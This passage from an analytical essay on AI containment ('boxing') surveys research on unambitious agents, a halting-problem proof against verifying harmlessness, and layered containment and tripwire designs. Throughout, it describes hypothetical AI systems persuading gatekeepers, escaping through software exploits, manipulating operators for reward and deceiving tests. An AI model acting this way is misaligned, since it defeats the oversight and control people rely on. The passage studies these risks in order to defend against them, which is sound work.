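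A laboratory could also give nobody the power to release the system. The guard would have no key, cable or password, and the laboratory would destroy the machine when the work was finished. Proponents of the argument can correctly reply that somebody still reads the output, and that a reader might build a second system outside or carry out a plan without understanding it. But persuading someone to spend months secretly building a machine is much harder than persuading them to press a button. The laboratory would give up any use of the system that requires access to the world, though it could still collect proofs that a simple program can check.

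The usual objection to all of these measures is that they make the system less useful. That may keep developers from adopting them, but it doesn't show that the measures would fail. *The AGI Containment Problem* sorts containment by how much of a burden it is. Light containment is about as much of a burden as adopting a software library, medium containment noticeably slows down the system or its developers, and heavy containment severely limits what anyone can do with the system. The paper judges that the research of 2016 needed only light containment and that researchers would be unlikely to adopt anything more. But it says light containment probably wouldn't be enough for an AGI that had shown it could improve itself.

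### A system with no reason to leave

Premise 2 is that the system wants to get out. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a theoretical agent that would not want to get out, even though it might know everything.

The agent is a reinforcement learner, meaning it chooses its actions to get as much of a numerical reward as it can. Such an agent would normally have a motive to seize control of whatever delivers the reward. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) gives the example of AIXI, an idealized learner that Hutter had defined earlier. If AIXI found a way to take over the world and give itself the maximum reward, it would do so.

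The new agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and a reward between 0 and 1. The work is divided into episodes, and the agent tries to maximize only the total reward for the current one. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode before the door unlocks and gives a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

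If the agent talks the operator into opening the door after step 40 of a 100-step episode, it loses up to 60 points and gains nothing, because its rewards for the episode are final before anything it has set in motion can happen outside. Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent would therefore stay on its task even if it became omniscient and saw exactly how to take over, so the design doesn't depend on keeping it ignorant. They also expect a sufficiently advanced agent to infer that there is an outside world without ever observing it.

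The agent still has a reason to influence the operator, who decides the rewards. It gains from giving answers that convince the operator, which need to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this by trial and error, as they do with other software faults. An operator could still leave with a convincing but mistaken medical answer and harm someone, even though the agent had no interest in what happened after the episode.

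The result assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that no information leaves while the door is shut. If some leaked out, the agent might be able to cause events outside that affected its reward before the episode ended, and it would again have a use for power.

The agent also has to learn that the outside world is useless to it, and experience alone might not teach it this. The agent could hypothesize that its reward is the number the operator types, or that it is the number stored in a certain part of the computer's memory. Its experience fits both hypotheses equally well if the two numbers have always matched. Under the second hypothesis, the agent could gain by tricking the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the memory.

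Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent prefer models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that needs ℓ units of memory gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is ½, needing ten more units cuts a model's weight by a factor of 1,024. They assume that the true model needs less memory than any accurate model in which the agent's rewards depend on its effects outside, because the true model can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. Given this assumption, the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models and stays with them approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

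The evidence for the assumption is modest. Among successful programs on a public leaderboard for learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. The guarantee holds only "eventually", which could be a long time, and it doesn't cover the episodes before then. Nobody could run the agent, because it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternative ones.

So the result doesn't help a laboratory that wants to box a system next year. But if the assumptions hold, a system can be extremely capable and know all about its guard without having any use for release, which changes what can be taken for granted in premise 2. In answer to Cegłowski, whose brilliant roommate had no ambition beyond playing video games, MIRI makes the related point that an AI could have limited ambitions but is unlikely to have them unless somebody works out how to build them in.

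### The theorem about harmful programs

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use the theory of computation to argue that containment is impossible, without assuming that the AI can persuade anyone to release it. Their proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Turing showed that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

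The proof supposes that somebody has written a perfect checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), which always finishes and correctly reports whether running program *R* on input *D* will harm people. Now take any program *T* with an input *I*, and write a new program called HaltHarm that does two things:

1. Run *T* on *I*.
2. Harm people.

HaltHarm reaches its second line only if *T* stops, so it harms people if and only if *T* stops on *I*. Anyone with the perfect checker could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether *T* stops on *I*, for any *T* and *I*. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the perfect checker can't exist.

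For example, *T* might search through the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Mathematicians have believed since the 18th century that there is no such number, but nobody has proved it. The checker would have to settle that question to determine whether this version of HaltHarm is dangerous. A cautious engineer could refuse to run the program without settling it, because its second line is an instruction to harm people.

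The proof is valid, but it concerns a different question from the one in the thought experiment. Alfonseca and colleagues introduce the proof by supposing that people have contained a superintelligence perfectly, and then ask whether experts could verify that it was safe to let out. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A box that never lets the machine act would prevent harm but would not meet this definition, because it would also block harmless actions.

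"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" defines a superintelligent machine as one that receives the state of the world as its input and can imitate any other program. The proof doesn't rely on this seemingly extreme assumption about the machine's knowledge. HaltHarm, the program used in the proof, takes only another program and some data for it as input. It needn't know that people exist, and it needn't be intelligent, since it is two lines long. The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim that a boxed system would understand its gatekeeper.

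The proof also assumes that the machine's programming language contains at least one operation that harms people. This assumption matters more for boxing, because a box is an attempt to take such operations away. The proof even relies on isolation being safe. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that running *T* can't hurt anyone because *T* is cut off from the outside world.

### Checking one program at a time

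Turing's result rules out a single method that can tell whether any program stops, but it's still possible to find out whether a particular program does. For example, a program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 stops. A checker can also be safe without being able to classify every program, if it can answer "harmless," "harmful" or "don't know" and its users run only the programs it has shown to be harmless. It will reject some harmless programs, and the theorem implies that no improvement will remove all of these mistakes, but it needn't approve a harmful one.

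Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers. These are simple programs that, for a given number of internal states, write as many symbols as possible on a blank tape and then stop. The best five-state program then known stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had been able to show whether about 40 others of that size ever stopped. An online collaboration settled the remaining cases in 2024 and proved that the record holder was the best possible. No general method exists for busy beavers either, but people solved the five-state case with a great deal of work on particular programs, though the six-state case is far harder.

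Real computers also have limited memory. A program with *n* bits of memory and no further input can be in at most 2ⁿ different states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. In principle, then, one could always find out whether it stops, but this is impractical because even one kilobyte of memory allows about 10²⁴⁰⁸ states. The obstacle for a real machine is the amount of computation required, which can vary enormously with how the builders designed it.

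Engineers use formal verification to prove useful facts about restricted kinds of program. Alfonseca and colleagues mention its use in train scheduling, and Cohen and colleagues would run their boxed agent on a formally verified operating system. Alfonseca and colleagues reject the approach for superintelligence because such a machine would use a fully general programming language, have powerful sensors and take in the state of the world. They think it would need these features to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

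The point about the language is weak, because a general language lets people write programs that nobody can verify but doesn't force them to. The point about the world is stronger. To prove that a medical system's advice will harm nobody, we would need an accurate mathematical description of patients, doctors and harm, and the proof would be only as good as that description. This is a serious practical problem, and it would remain even if Turing's theorem were false.

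The paper's conclusion is milder than its title. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people handle other problems of this kind with approximate solutions, so the best case is an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. An earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), gives the same proof without this concession. A laboratory that could make the error rate as small as it liked would have a better safeguard than any bank vault. But the theorem doesn't establish how small anyone could make the rate for a system trying to pass the check.

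### Time for testing

Most designers of containment systems don't claim that a box would hold forever. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, accept that containment is "not a long-term solution." They want it while developers build and test systems that learn what people value and don't resist correction. A system with both properties wouldn't need a box, but developers are very unlikely to get them right the first time. Chalmers had hoped for a similar initial period of containment with systems near the human level.

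In *The AGI Containment Problem*, the same three writers show why even a harmless-looking test might need a container. They imagine an AGI that learns to play the video game Super Mario Brothers and whose only goal is a high score. Human players have already found bugs in such games that let them run their own code and set the score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number that fits in the space for it. The AGI might find these bugs too, then look for flaws in the software running the game and end up controlling the server. It might discover only then that people and the internet exist. In the boxing argument, the system has to understand people to get out, whereas this AGI gets out through a technical breach before it learns about them.

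Babcock and colleagues looked up the main products for isolating software and found that all of them had critical flaws within the previous two years. They saw no reason to think any of these products would withstand an intelligence greater than ours. Disconnecting the machine from the internet helps, but it doesn't stop a system from corrupting the test results or altering the hardware. They therefore recommend several different kinds of barriers, together with tripwires that the system can't inspect and that shut it down if it misbehaves.

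Time for testing is useful only if the tests are informative, and a system that knows it is being tested will probably try to pass. Danaher's worry applies here, though it is less severe if testers can check for deception without relying on the system's behavior.

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) collects more than 50 containment measures and arranges them in four levels, modeled on those of a nuclear power plant. The levels are making the design as safe as possible, limiting the system's abilities and watching for the moment it turns against its builders, isolating it from the world, and preparing ways to stop it if it escapes. Turchin thinks many independent measures could give a fairly high chance of containing a human-level system but might not contain a superintelligence. He considers failure inevitable in the long run and concludes that people should use the most capable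 systems only a limited number of times.

In his example, each use carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error. The chance of getting through 1,000 uses without one is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 90%.

For 10,000 uses it falls to about 37%, and for a million it is practically zero. A laboratory might therefore use the system once, to write a narrow program that searches for drugs, and then run that program as often as needed. Somebody would have to check the program carefully, because an untrusted system wrote it.

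The 1 in 10,000 is an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from one use to the next, which would be wrong for a system that remembered earlier sessions or waited for a good opportunity. The assumption that the measures fail independently is just as doubtful. If their failures were unrelated, four barriers that each fail one time in ten would all fail at once only one time in 10,000. But an operator with authority to switch off all four could be talked into doing so in one conversation.

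Turchin also disputes how much intelligence can do without knowledge. He thinks the danger depends on a combination of general problem-solving ability, general knowledge of the world, and specific skills such as programming. Writers on AI safety had typically assumed that unlimited problem-solving ability would make up for a near-total lack of the other two. He suggests that in practice a system with some of each might be able to escape. If so, giving a modest system a lot of knowledge could make it dangerous well before anyone would call it a superintelligence, and withholding knowledge could postpone the danger.

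### Developers who don't seal the box

Turchin calls boxing a local solution, because it protects nobody from a developer who refuses to use it. Leading developers now routinely let their systems use the internet, run code and operate other software, because these abilities make the systems much more useful.

Yudkowsky no longer puts the gatekeeper at the center of his case. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. A better box would do little to address their concern when developers connect their systems to the internet anyway. The unauthorized access by AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 came mainly through technical and configuration failures rather than a gatekeeper's decision to release a system. Someone who believed that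 a well-chosen gatekeeper would never give in could still share much of Yudkowsky and Soares's concern, because a system that is already connected can act without being released by a gatekeeper.
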